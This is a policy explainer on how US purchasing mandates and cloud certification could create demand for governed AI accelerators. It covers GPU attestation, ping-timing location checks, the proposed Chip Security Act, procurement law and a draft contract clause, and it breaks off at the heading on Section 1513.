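# Government purchasing rules and cloud certification as a source of demand for governed AI chips

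## What is a governed accelerator, and what would a purchasing mandate ask for?

An accelerator is a data-centre chip built for AI computation. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another. Developers train and run large AI models on thousands of accelerators at once. Only a few companies design the most advanced ones, and the supply chain for these chips runs through a small number of allied countries. For that reason, some researchers and legislators have tried to attach rules about AI computing to the chips themselves.

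A governed accelerator is an AI chip with at least one working governance mechanism, which is a feature that lets someone other than the operator verify or limit how or where the operator uses the chip. The mechanism can be in the chip itself, its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware) or its enclosure.

A government can order companies to fit these features, or it can decline to buy chips without them. A purchasing mandate is a rule that a government body may buy or use only products with a stated feature. Purchases by everyone bound by the rule make up captive demand, so chipmakers would know that some buyers must choose the governed version. The larger hope is spillover, where buyers not bound by the mandate also get the feature, perhaps because one product line is cheaper to make than two.

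### What the chips would do

Most governance mechanisms rely on remote attestation, in which a device sends a signed statement about its identity and the firmware and software it runs. A party or service elsewhere, called the verifier, checks the statement and decides whether to accept it. The signature depends on the root of trust, the small part of the chip that holds its secret key and measures the first code to run. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives several commercial precedents, including Google's remote checks of the machines in its own data centres. The paper also defines the governance mechanisms that would build on attestation.

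Location verification works by timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a ping, which the chip signs and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the signed reply arrives 30 milliseconds after the ping left, the chip is at most 200 × 30 ÷ 2 = 3,000 kilometres away. In an example from CNAS, a server in Australia pings a chip in Indonesia, and a fast enough reply shows that the chip cannot be in China. A slow network, or an operator who delays the reply, can only make the chip look farther away. The method establishes the chip's maximum distance from the server but not its exact location, and it assumes that the signing key has stayed inside the chip. The working paper cites an estimate that a software-only version would cost under $1 million.

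Metering means counting elapsed time, arithmetic operations, power drawn, and data moved to memory. A cloud company or regulator could use these counts to tell whether a customer is doing a large training run, without seeing the customer's code or data. Nvidia's GPUs already contain some of the necessary counters, but an outsider has little reason to trust a count if the operator can alter it.

An operating licence goes further by limiting use. The chip needs a valid licence to run. When the licence lapses, after a set time or amount of computation, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new one. CNAS calls its version "offline licensing" and does not advocate a remote off switch. The difference is small, because whoever withholds a renewal also stops the chip, only later. A related limit, bandwidth bottlenecking, caps the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed. The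 buyer can still use the chips for ordinary work but cannot join them into a cluster large enough to train a frontier model.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024), on which the working paper builds, found that products from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had much of the required functionality. However, their makers had not typically designed these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. The study estimated that adequate protection would take 18 months to engineer at best, and up to four years. A purchasing rule would therefore have to distinguish what agencies can require of chips on sale now from what they can require of a later generation.

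### Attested hardware and governed hardware

Attested hardware proves its state to its user. For example, a hospital that rents GPUs from a cloud company can ask for a signed statement of the chip's state before sending it patient records. With governed hardware, a regulator, an export authority, or the chipmaker acting for one of them also receives evidence or sets limits. The electronics can be identical, but the two differ in who verifies the evidence and whether it covers location or use as well as firmware.

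Agencies have their own reasons to want attested hardware, because they worry about tampered firmware and about cloud staff reading their data. A security officer drafting a rule to address those worries would require that the agency be able to verify the accelerators it uses. A chipmaker could fully comply with a chip that no outside body can check or limit, so these purchases would not be demand for governed accelerators. They would still be useful, because trustworthy location checks and metering need the same signing key and root of trust.

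### Built in, switched on, reporting

A feature can be a default to three degrees. It is built in if the chip has it, switched on if it is active when the chip ships, and reporting if it sends evidence to an outside verifier.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service relies on a small program that runs on the host machine and streams data on power, temperature, performance and configuration to a managed cloud service, according to a summary on the developer site daily.dev. On Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the service also checks the GPU's integrity by attestation. Those chips so have a built-in capacity to attest, but Nvidia's service receives the evidence only once somebody runs the program.

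Using the service has been optional for most owners, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would become mandatory for some of them. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out Nvidia GPUs will have to use the service to show where each GPU is. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control arm, uses the records in its audits. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

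So the same model of chip can be at "built in" in Virginia and at "reporting" in Malaysia. Only the first degree comes with every chip. A vendor can set the other two for each customer through software or contract terms. This limits what spillover could achieve, because a private buyer might receive all the circuits that a government paid for but never send any data to a verifier.

In its January study, CNAS accepted the first degree as a starting point. The features would be mandatory in the most powerful chips, but nobody would have to use them straight away; they would be ready if a threat or an international agreement required them. This is a reasonable plan for a slow-moving industry, but nobody finds out whether a dormant mechanism works until it is needed.

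### Three routes to captive demand

In the simplest route, an agency such as a defence department or a national laboratory buys servers under a contract that specifies the feature. The agency usually operates the servers too, so a governance mechanism in the strict sense would let some other body check or limit the government's own machines.

A second route is through public computing programmes, which offer publicly funded supercomputers or pools of accelerators to researchers, agencies or firms. The funding body can require governed accelerators in the machine's specification or in the terms of the grant. The people who then use them are mostly outside government.

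The third route runs through certified cloud providers, which a government has approved to handle its data. In the United States, this approval comes through FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. A certifier could make governed accelerators a condition of approval. Providers would then buy the chips to keep their government customers, and the government would buy none itself. How much hardware this route reaches depends on how much of a provider's fleet the certification covers.

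Whatever the route, the drafters would have to name the products, the mechanism, how far it must be enabled by default, the verifier, and who may grant exceptions. A demanding mandate might require each accelerator to produce a signed statement of its identity, firmware version and region every day, and require the supplier to pass that statement to a named verifier. A weak mandate might require only that the accelerator support attestation, without requiring anyone to report the results.

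The drafters would also need a standard that a laboratory can test against. CNAS wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to collate existing standards and fill the gaps. CNAS considered the most notable existing standard to be FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for cryptographic modules, which has four levels of security.

### From export promises to purchase promises

The idea of rewarding chipmakers for governance features developed within export control policy. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its limits on chip sales to China. It also invited proposals for hardware that could restrict the training of powerful AI models, and indicated that it could exempt such chips from some controls. Three months later, CNAS recommended that the Commerce Department offer "advance export market commitments".

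The phrase adapts the term "advance market commitment," a binding contract in which a government guarantees a viable market for a product once somebody has developed it. Governments have used such contracts to draw private money into vaccines. Instead of a purchase, CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department specify a set of security features and promise better access to foreign markets for chips that have them. The department might agree not to extend controls to new countries, relax its presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China, or move to narrower controls on particular uses and users.

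Part of the attraction was that the research could be done without public money. Export restrictions had cost chip firms so much revenue that the chance to win some of it back could lead them to fund the research themselves.

The December working paper kept that order of preference, with conditional export licences among its main recommendations and guaranteed government purchases in a footnote as the alternative. Under the licences, a chip bound for Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates would face a presumption of approval if it had secure location verification and a presumption of denial if it didn't. Under the alternative, the government could commit to buying a certain quantity of chips with the mechanisms at a set price, or subsidise each sale by a set amount, but CNAS named no quantity, price or agency.

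Under a purchasing mandate, the government promises that whatever accelerators it buys will have the feature, but it doesn't promise to buy a set volume, as it would under the advance market commitment in that footnote. The mandate costs taxpayers less because agencies would have bought accelerators anyway, so the added cost is the premium for the feature plus whatever the agencies lose by having fewer suppliers to choose from. CNAS's fiscal reason for preferring export promises therefore has less force against a mandate than against a guaranteed purchase. But the chipmaker also gets less, because if agencies delay orders or obtain waivers, captive demand shrinks and the government owes the company nothing.

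Congress has mostly followed the export route. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), a Reuters report from November, described four chip bills that legislators were pressing their colleagues to pass:

- the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips;
- the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track where those chips are;
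- the Match Act, which would press allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China;
- the Remote Access Security Act, aimed at Chinese firms that rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

None of the four is a purchasing rule. Apart from the footnote, CNAS's recommendations don't include purchasing or cloud-certification mandates for governed accelerators either.

Legislators already write purchasing rules for semiconductors. The defence bill that the House passed in July would stop the Pentagon from buying certain silicon-carbide semiconductors made in China, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). That rule restricts chips by origin and sets no requirement for what a chip can prove. Section 1513 of the previous year's defence act, which deals with security requirements for the AI that the Pentagon buys,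 is more relevant to governed chips.

### The Chip Security Act stops at the border

Of the four bills, the Chip Security Act comes closest to requiring governed accelerators. In June, Representative Huizenga proposed adding a version of it to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered product that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the product to a destination of concern, such as a country under a US arms embargo. Covered products include data-centre accelerators and the computers that contain them, but not ordinary central processors or network switches.

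The bill defines a mechanism loosely. Location pings through a trusted server, periodic on-site audits, and periodic "attestations" all qualify. In this bill, an attestation is a company's assurance that it can account for all its chips, not a signed statement from a device. The Secretary may also accept anything else that gives significant confidence, and may vary the requirement by region and by company.

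In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could hide chips before the auditors arrive. If the Commerce Department settled on audits, exporters could comply without chipmakers building any mechanism into the chip.

Huizenga's June text also gives the department more discretion than the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which Rehman quotes as requiring verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires it to the extent consistent with the department's own recommendations, which are due in a report to Congress 210 days after enactment. The Secretary could also waive the requirement if it placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and certain other conditions held.

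Under the section's disclaimers, nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing or any other mechanism that may hinder the chip's functions, to require location verification that needs physical changes to hardware, or to apply the rules to covered products in the United States. Read literally, these disclaimers do not forbid the department from going further abroad, and the text lets it add "enhanced" mechanisms after a later review. There is little to extend domestically, because the requirements apply to export, re-export and foreign transfer, and not to an accelerator that an American company installs in Ohio.

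Chipmakers' ability to meet the strongest option is less doubtful than it was. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it, though he has nothing in writing. There is better evidence from November 2026, when Nvidia decided to demand proof of location from foreign cloud companies, but this shows only that it can run such a system among customers who cooperate.

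The bill's prospects improved quickly at the end of 2026. A move in July to put three China-focused export measures into the defence bill had drawn a protest from Beijing (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). The next day, Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*) reported that Scott's was the last approval needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The leaders expected to release the package within days.

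As of 4 December, the Chip Security Act was close to passage but not yet law, and its final wording may differ from the June amendment. As Faisal describes it, the act would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips, which suggests that it still covers only exports and still allows a choice of mechanisms.

If so, a chipmaker could satisfy the act with firmware that it activates only on exported units, and keep selling American customers a version that doesn't report to anyone. CNAS's original case went beyond smuggling. In its January study, CNAS also envisioned developers using on-chip mechanisms to back up what they told the government about very large training runs. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report those runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

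Purchasing rules would cover the chips that the export bills do not, without regulating private buyers. But if an agency copied the act's definition of a chip security mechanism into a contract, suppliers could qualify with an annual inventory. To create demand for governed accelerators, the contract would have to remove audits and company assurances from that definition and specify a mechanism in the chip or its firmware.

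## What can an AI chip prove about itself today, and can a contract rely on it?

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can already prove to an outsider that they are genuine and run firmware and driver versions that Nvidia has approved. They cannot prove where they are, who owns them or what they are training. An agency could therefore enforce a contract clause about identity and firmware now. Enforcing a clause about location would require a separate timing test, and enforcing one about use would require hardware that is still at the design stage.

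### One attestation, step by step

Attestation on Nvidia GPUs grew out of confidential computing, which lets a customer rent a machine whose owner cannot read the customer's data. The customer's program runs in a protected virtual machine on the central processor, and the hardware encrypts whatever passes between that virtual machine and the GPU. Nvidia introduced the feature with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but published few details. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how the feature works from intercepted traffic between an H100 and its driver software.

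1. The factory burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into fuses on the chip. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and only one security processor on the chip can read it. Nvidia signs a certificate that vouches for it.
2. At start-up, the GPU runs code that is fixed in the silicon. This code checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it. The GPU also measures the firmware by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the firmware does. It combines measurements with its fused secret to make a second key, the attestation key.
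3. The verifier sends the GPU a random number. The GPU has to include this number in its answer, so an operator cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The GPU returns a report signed with the attestation key. On the H100 the report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, plus data identifying the driver and firmware versions. The verifier checks the signature through a chain of five certificates that ends at Nvidia, and asks an Nvidia service whether any of them has been revoked.
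5. The verifier downloads reference values, the hashes that Nvidia's approved versions ought to produce, and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.
6. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state and release data to it, or the key to encrypted data.

The newer Blackwell generation changes some of the start-up hardware but keeps the general arrangement. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a B200 that releases its session keys, which encrypt the traffic, only after the certificate chain and report pass verification.

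Nvidia is involved in almost every step. It certifies the chip's identity, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. It also offers a remote service that compares the chip's measurements with the reference values. Intel has its own verifier, but in the joint set-up Intel documents, Nvidia's service still checks the GPU.

An agency can run the verifier itself. Nvidia supplies software for local checks, and anyone can query the reference values, according to a wiki page of the IETF, the internet standards body. The agency would then not depend on Nvidia for the verdict, but it would still be checking Nvidia's chip against reference values that Nvidia supplied. A pass means that the firmware is the approved version, but that version may have a flaw.

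Outsiders have trouble looking for such flaws. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers, the small storage locations software uses to manage the chip, and found that confidential mode hid nearly all of them from the host machine. But 1,042 fields still returned values, and Nvidia has not published what most of its registers do. The researchers asked Nvidia to explain the exposed ones. A purchasing agency has more leverage than a research team and could make that documentation a condition of sale.

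AMD offers comparable features. AMD (2026) lists secure boot, a hardware-based identity and attestation for its MI350P accelerator, which customers can pair with AMD's server processors for confidential work. AMD has also launched the MI400 series, and a buyer should ask AMD to confirm in writing that those chips have the same features.

Google uses attestation within its own cloud. According to InfoQ (2025), it extended its Titanium security architecture, which includes an on-chip root of trust called Caliptra, to TPUs from the sixth generation onwards. Google says a server can join Private AI Compute, its service for processing personal data, only after passing attestation. Google designs the chip, operates the machine and checks the result, so an outside verifier would need Google to share the evidence.

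### What it costs to switch on

Confidential computing slows the machine down, though usually by less than people expect. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai ran the same jobs on one server with eight B200 GPUs, first with the protection on and then off. Well-configured inference (running a trained model) lost about 1–3% of its throughput, and training across the eight GPUs lost 10–13%.

The calculations ran at the same speed as without protection. The delay came from encrypting communication, which added about 12 microseconds each time the central processor sent the GPU a piece of work. In a synthetic test that sent 181 pieces one by one for each step, the step took 2.41 times as long as it did without protection. Bundling the pieces into one submission reduced this to 1.04 times. Poor configuration of this sort explains most of the 30–40% losses that some operators see with standard software.

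Bundling doesn't help much with training, because the GPUs constantly exchange data and the hardware has to encrypt all of it. If the same loss held across a large cluster, which the study did not test, an agency would need 100 to 150 extra GPUs for every 1,000 to finish a training run on time. That would be a serious expense for a national laboratory but a minor one for an agency that mostly runs a chatbot.

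A contract can require attestation without requiring confidential computing for every job. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, told a conference in June that the company was extending attestation beyond confidential computing, including to Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring service. According to a post on Nvidia's developer site, the service gives owners an integrity check on each supported GPU every day or on demand, a pass or fail from Nvidia's verifier, and a downloadable report on the whole fleet.

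The drafter should therefore decide what the agency is worried about. If the agency is worried that cloud staff might read its data, it needs confidential mode and should budget for the loss. If it only wants to know that nobody has tampered with the firmware, a daily integrity check is enough.

### What the signed report leaves out

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists every result that a GPU check can return, including the hardware model, a unique device identifier, the driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot is on, whether debugging is off, whether the random number matches, and whether the measurements match. It has no entry for location, owner or workload.

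The list's architecture check accepts only the Ampere and Hopper generations, while Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the two generations after Hopper. Nvidia's documentation may have fallen behind its products. A contract that cites the list should specify which version it means and require the supplier to confirm that the list applies to the chips on order.

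The check does not show where a GPU is, because no step in the sequence depends on location. A GPU shipped from Virginia to another country would keep the same fused key, load the same firmware and pass the same check. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points to this gap in Nvidia's scheme and proposes adding location evidence from the network.

A chip also cannot prove who owns it. Its device identifier distinguishes it from other GPUs, but someone has to keep a register linking each identifier to a buyer. An agency can build its own register by asking for the identifiers at delivery. A regulator who wanted to track chips through resale would need a central register and a rule requiring sellers to update it.

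The GPU's report also shows very little about the work being done. It covers firmware, driver and configuration, which are the same whether the GPU is forecasting the weather or training a frontier model. The protected virtual machine on the central processor can sign a measurement of the software it loaded at launch, so a verifier could recognise a program whose measurement it already had. That measurement would not show how long a training run lasted or how many other machines took part. Confidential mode also makes outside observation harder, because Nvidia disables detailed profiling and fine-grained timing in it to stop those tools leaking protected data.

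For a whole cluster, it is difficult to confirm that every part has been checked. If 990 GPUs pass, their results give no information about another ten that never reported. The network cards and switches that join GPUs have their own attestation, which Nvidia documents separately, and someone must also establish that all these parts belong to the same machine. Nertney and Gilson listed this as an unsolved problem, along with inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policy.

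Nvidia's latest systems narrow the gap. The Vera Rubin NVL72 puts 72 GPUs and 36 central processors in a rack. Nvidia says the product is in full production and that its confidential computing now extends across the full rack. But large clusters have many racks. Nvidia and a company called Noetra are planning an installation with 27,500 of these GPUs, which would fill about 382 racks. A verifier would have to collect hundreds of rack results and check them against an inventory.

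Workload, cluster configuration and location each pose a separate engineering problem for verification, and attestation alone solves none of the three. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report from a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, treats them separately and lists open questions for each. Location verification is the closest to practical use.

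### How a reply time limits distance

Suppose a server at a known location sends a random number to a GPU and receives the signed answer 10 milliseconds later. The signal travelled both ways, so each leg took at most 5 milliseconds. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the GPU is within 5 × 300 = 1,500 kilometres of the server. Light in optical fibre covers only about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which lowers the limit to 5 × 200 = 1,000 kilometres.

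The smaller figure holds only if the signal travelled through fibre the whole way. Radio links carry signals at close to the vacuum speed, so a cautious verifier should use 1,500 kilometres. If a prohibited border is 1,200 kilometres from the server, only the fibre calculation rules out the far side. To rule it out at the vacuum speed, the reply has to arrive in less than 2 × 1,200 ÷ 300 = 8 milliseconds. A contract should state that time as well as the distance, so that both parties know what counts as a pass.

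Data takes indirect routes through real networks, and the GPU takes time to sign. Each millisecond of added delay raises the cautious limit by 150 kilometres, so an honest operator can fail the test if the nearest server is too far away. Placing servers closer would address this. Using several servers also narrows down the chip's location, because the chip has to be inside all of their circles.

The method is much less precise than GPS, but a short reply time is harder to fake than a GPS signal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that people can easily fake GPS signals, which are also too weak to get through data-centre walls.

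Nvidia's monitoring software already estimates a GPU's location from the delay between the GPU and Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as looking up its internet address would, according to a PC Guide report citing Reuters. When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, it stressed that its GPUs had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors." A customer who wants a firm limit on how far the chip is from a server, not just a likely location, would need the raw reply times, the server locations and proof that the chip's own key signed the replies.

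### Feasible, but for whom?

The most careful recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Tracking AI Chips* compares the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It rates timed pings and physical inspections as the most feasible, ahead of inventory software, video inspections and schemes in which owners mail chips in for examination. Pings cost less than inspections and scale more easily, while inspectors can follow up a suspicious result.

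CSET concluded that the government could deploy such a system at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". The system would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. But CSET also found significant shortcomings that limit the net value of location checks, and thought these had received too little attention in the debate.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), was less guarded. It estimated that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million, including several years of maintenance. The two estimates don't cover quite the same thing, since CSET's preferred system includes inspections. An agency should treat the lower figure as the price of the software and expect to pay more for a working enforcement programme.

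CSET also recommended that a single body know where each chip is meant to be, even after resale, and that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia's service does not meet the second condition. A purchasing agency can fix this fairly easily by naming an independent verifier in the contract, and it already knows where it asked the supplier to install the machines.

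The chip industry's objections are broader. In its March statement, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2026) opposed "blanket mandates" for on-chip mechanisms and warned that complex and unproven features could undermine global trust in American chips. In a joint letter, CCIA and other industry groups, among them the association itself, asked legislators to have NIST and industry engineers evaluate the options before Congress imposed any requirement. (CCIA is the Computer & Communications Industry Association.)

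Some of this is hard to reconcile with Representative Foster's account that Nvidia privately called chip tracking feasible. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America. Even if Foster is right, Nvidia might have meant only that a GPU can answer a ping, and not that the answer can be trusted when the chip's owner is trying to deceive the verifier.

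The industry's feasibility objection is weak for a contract with a cooperative supplier, because software on existing chips is enough. The groups' request for testing is more reasonable. A small government purchase would be a good place to test, since a failure would affect one customer and not every export.

An agency should not rely on a signed report alone to protect it from a dishonest operator who controls the building, and should keep the right to inspect. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated current commercial protections, and Gu and colleagues note that sophisticated physical attacks are outside the scope of Nvidia's confidential computing.

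### Hardware built to resist its owner

The best-developed proposal for stronger hardware is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Part II* of a three-part study for the British research funder ARIA (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets out the engineering options. The two main components would be a guarantee processor, to monitor what the accelerator does and check it against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure, to stop the owner from interfering with that processor.

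In the most robust version, the guarantee processor sits on the accelerator's data path, so all information entering or leaving the accelerator has to pass through it. Engineers might put it there by replacing the network card. The processor could then count the operations in a training run, including one spread over many accelerators, and certify that the total stayed under a limit. The auditor would see the result but not the model or its data. A set number of named parties would have to approve any change to the rules.

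How strong the enclosure has to be depends on the promise. If an inspector only wants to know what happened in the past, visible evidence of tampering is enough. But an operator that has promised to respect a limit in future could break open the enclosure and exceed the limit before anyone saw the evidence. For that case, Petrie and Aarne propose an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator when attacked. A government buyer could reasonably ask what happens after a false alarm, which Petrie and Aarne aim to make rare.

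They wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, but by their own estimates that would be hard with fully integrated hardware. Adding the components to all leading designs might take 1–4 years. Older chips would then take another 2.7–3.9 years to drop out of frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7–7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. If the leading chipmakers began in December 2026, the changeover would finish between the middle of 2030 and late 2034.

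Faster options are somewhat less secure. Engineers could attach a guarantee processor to existing machines, but an attacker might find it easier to separate from the accelerator. Firmware updates would be quicker still and could add an operating licence to existing GPUs, but they would rely on the protection the chip already has. The bill Foster plans for the new year, which would require licences for operating advanced GPUs, would need a mechanism of this kind.

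Cost is a constraint too. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that the tolerable added cost is 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if developers needed the feature to comply with regulations, and 20% only with high-level backing. Confidential training loses 10–13% of throughput on B200s, which would exceed the 5% figure if lost throughput counts as cost. A flexHEG would do different work and might be cheaper, but nobody can put a reliable price in a contract until engineers have built and tested one.

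### A clause that an agency could test

An agency buying accelerators today should ask for evidence it can check without relying on the supplier's word. The draft below would suit a purchase of Nvidia's Blackwell or Vera Rubin systems. Its time limits and penalties are illustrative, and an agency would adjust them to the sensitivity of the work.

| Term | Draft requirement | Can an agency buy it today? |
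|---|---|---|
| Claim | Each accelerator returns a signed report that shows its identity, secure boot on, debugging off, and every measurement matching. | Yes |
| Coverage | The supplier lists every device identifier at delivery. Every listed device must report, and a missing report counts as a failure. | Yes, device by device. A single proof for a whole cluster is not yet available. |
| Verifier | The agency, or an independent body that it names, sends the random challenge and checks the answer. | Partly. Nvidia's service is ready to use; an independent verifier takes some setting up. |
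| Reference values | The verifier uses the chipmaker's published values for driver and firmware versions that the agency has approved, and keeps a dated copy. | Yes |
| Frequency | The check runs at delivery, every 24 hours in service, after each firmware update, and before the agency releases sensitive data. | Yes |
| Failed check | The operator removes the device from agency work within one hour. The supplier repairs or replaces it within ten working days and receives no payment for the time lost. | Yes, through ordinary contract terms |
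| Location (optional) | The device answers a signed ping from a named server within a stated number of milliseconds. Two failures in a row lead to an inspection. | Partly. Nvidia estimates location, but an independent timing service would need a pilot. |
| Use (optional) | The device reports total training computation, or stops at an agreed limit. | No |

The coverage row is important because it stops a company from leaving out GPUs that send nothing. Suppose a cloud company lists 1,000 GPUs, of which 985 pass, five fail and ten send nothing. The contract treats this as 15 failures, and the company has to take all 15 out of service. Without the list, it could omit the ten that sent nothing and report that 985 of 990 had passed. The list still can't reveal a GPU that the company never declared, which is another reason to keep inspections.

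Chipmakers regularly issue new firmware to fix security flaws, so the verifier's list of approved versions needs regular updates too. If the agency takes three months to approve an update, the operator must either run the old firmware or fail every daily check until then. The contract could avoid this by setting a short deadline for approval and temporarily permitting urgent fixes.

Before signing, the agency can test the clause on a few machines, because a supplier that fails with ten GPUs is unlikely to succeed with 10,000. The agency should confirm that an unmodified GPU passes, that a GPU with an unapproved driver version fails, that the verifier rejects a report containing the previous day's random number, and that unplugging a listed GPU raises an alarm within a day.

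If the agency is the verifier, it is buying attested hardware, which cloud companies already sell to private customers who want their data protected. To buy governed accelerators, the agency would need a contract that sends the attestation results to a body outside both the agency and the operator, and that includes at least the location term. The chips would be the same, but the agency would have to let an outside body know where its computing is.

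## What do United States purchasing rules already require of AI hardware?

No federal rule for buying AI yet requires agencies or their contractors to use accelerators that can attest. Section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 comes closest. It orders the Pentagon to write security requirements for the companies that develop or host its AI, but a year later the Pentagon does not appear to have published any. The rules that deal with chips directly cover their origin but not their capabilities.

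### How a requirement reaches a contractor

A purchasing law binds agencies directly and companies through their contracts. After Congress passes the law, officials write it into the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal buying, or into the Pentagon's supplement to it, the DFARS. The regulation provides standard wording for a solicitation provision, which a company answers when it bids, and for a contract clause, which binds the company that wins. Someone must then check compliance, and certain officials can grant waivers.

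A planned ban on certain Chinese-made semiconductors shows how a law becomes a contract requirement. Congress enacted the ban in December 2022 as Section 5949 of that year's defence act, effective 23 December 2027. The FAR Council (2026), the group of agencies that maintains the Federal Acquisition Regulation, asked for early comments in May 2024 and published a proposed rule in February 2026. Under the proposal, a bidder would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into the chips in its products and certify that it is not offering any banned ones. If it found one, it would have to disclose the chip with its offer so that the agency could decide whether an exception or waiver applies. The winning contractor would have to include the clause in its subcontracts for electronics and report any banned chip it later discovered within 72 hours of finding it.

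An agency head could waive the ban for renewable periods of up to two years. They would first have to find that no compliant product was available when needed at a price that was not prohibitive, and that the waiver would not compromise critical national security interests. Agencies could keep equipment they already own. Commercial products with no alternative source would have an extra year, until December 2028.

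If a mandate for governed accelerators included the same waiver, it would be weakest at the start, when few chips complied and their makers could charge a lot for them. Agencies would then have good grounds for waivers, and captive demand would shrink just when chipmakers were deciding whether to add the feature. Drafters could reduce this risk by requiring each waiver to give the date the agency expects to buy a compliant chip.

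The government estimates that the semiconductor ban would cost about $1.86 billion over ten years, before discounting, including $530 million in the first year. Companies would bear about 97% of the total cost. The ban covers almost everything electronic that agencies buy, including small purchases, so suppliers have to trace chips through long supply chains. An accelerator mandate would cover far fewer products, and the buyer of an AI server already knows which accelerator is in it.

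### The preference for commercial products

Since 1994, federal law has required agencies to buy commercial products when those products meet their needs, and to describe their needs in a way that lets commercial suppliers compete. Congress wanted agencies to stop paying for special government versions of products already sold to the public.

The same policy makes new purchasing laws harder to apply to commercial goods. A law that does not expressly cover them and carries no criminal or civil penalties of its own applies to them only if the FAR Council determines in writing that exempting them would not be in the government's best interest. Applying such a law to off-the-shelf goods, which companies sell to the government in the same form as to everyone else, requires a separate determination by the Administrator for Federal Procurement Policy. Section 5949 neither expressly covers commercial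 goods nor carries such penalties. The FAR Council still plans to apply the ban to commercial products, and notes that semiconductors count as off-the-shelf goods. It would exempt most commercial services, such as hotel rooms, where the risk is low and the government is a very small part of the market.

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are commercial products too. A law requiring governed accelerators should therefore state that it applies to commercial and off-the-shelf products. Otherwise its effect on nearly every accelerator that agencies buy would depend on later decisions by procurement officials.

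The preference also affects which features an agency can reasonably demand. Nvidia's Blackwell chips already offer attestation, so requiring it fits the policy well. The legal definition of a commercial product allows minor modifications to meet a government need, and a small firmware change might qualify. A chip with a separate guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, as in the flexHEG proposal, probably would not. An agency that wanted one would have to justify and pay for a custom product.

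Congress may strengthen the preference. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists a House provision, Section 803, that would limit the use of certain acquisition clauses in contracts for commercial products. If enacted, the provision could make it harder to add a new hardware clause to those contracts.

### What Section 1513 orders

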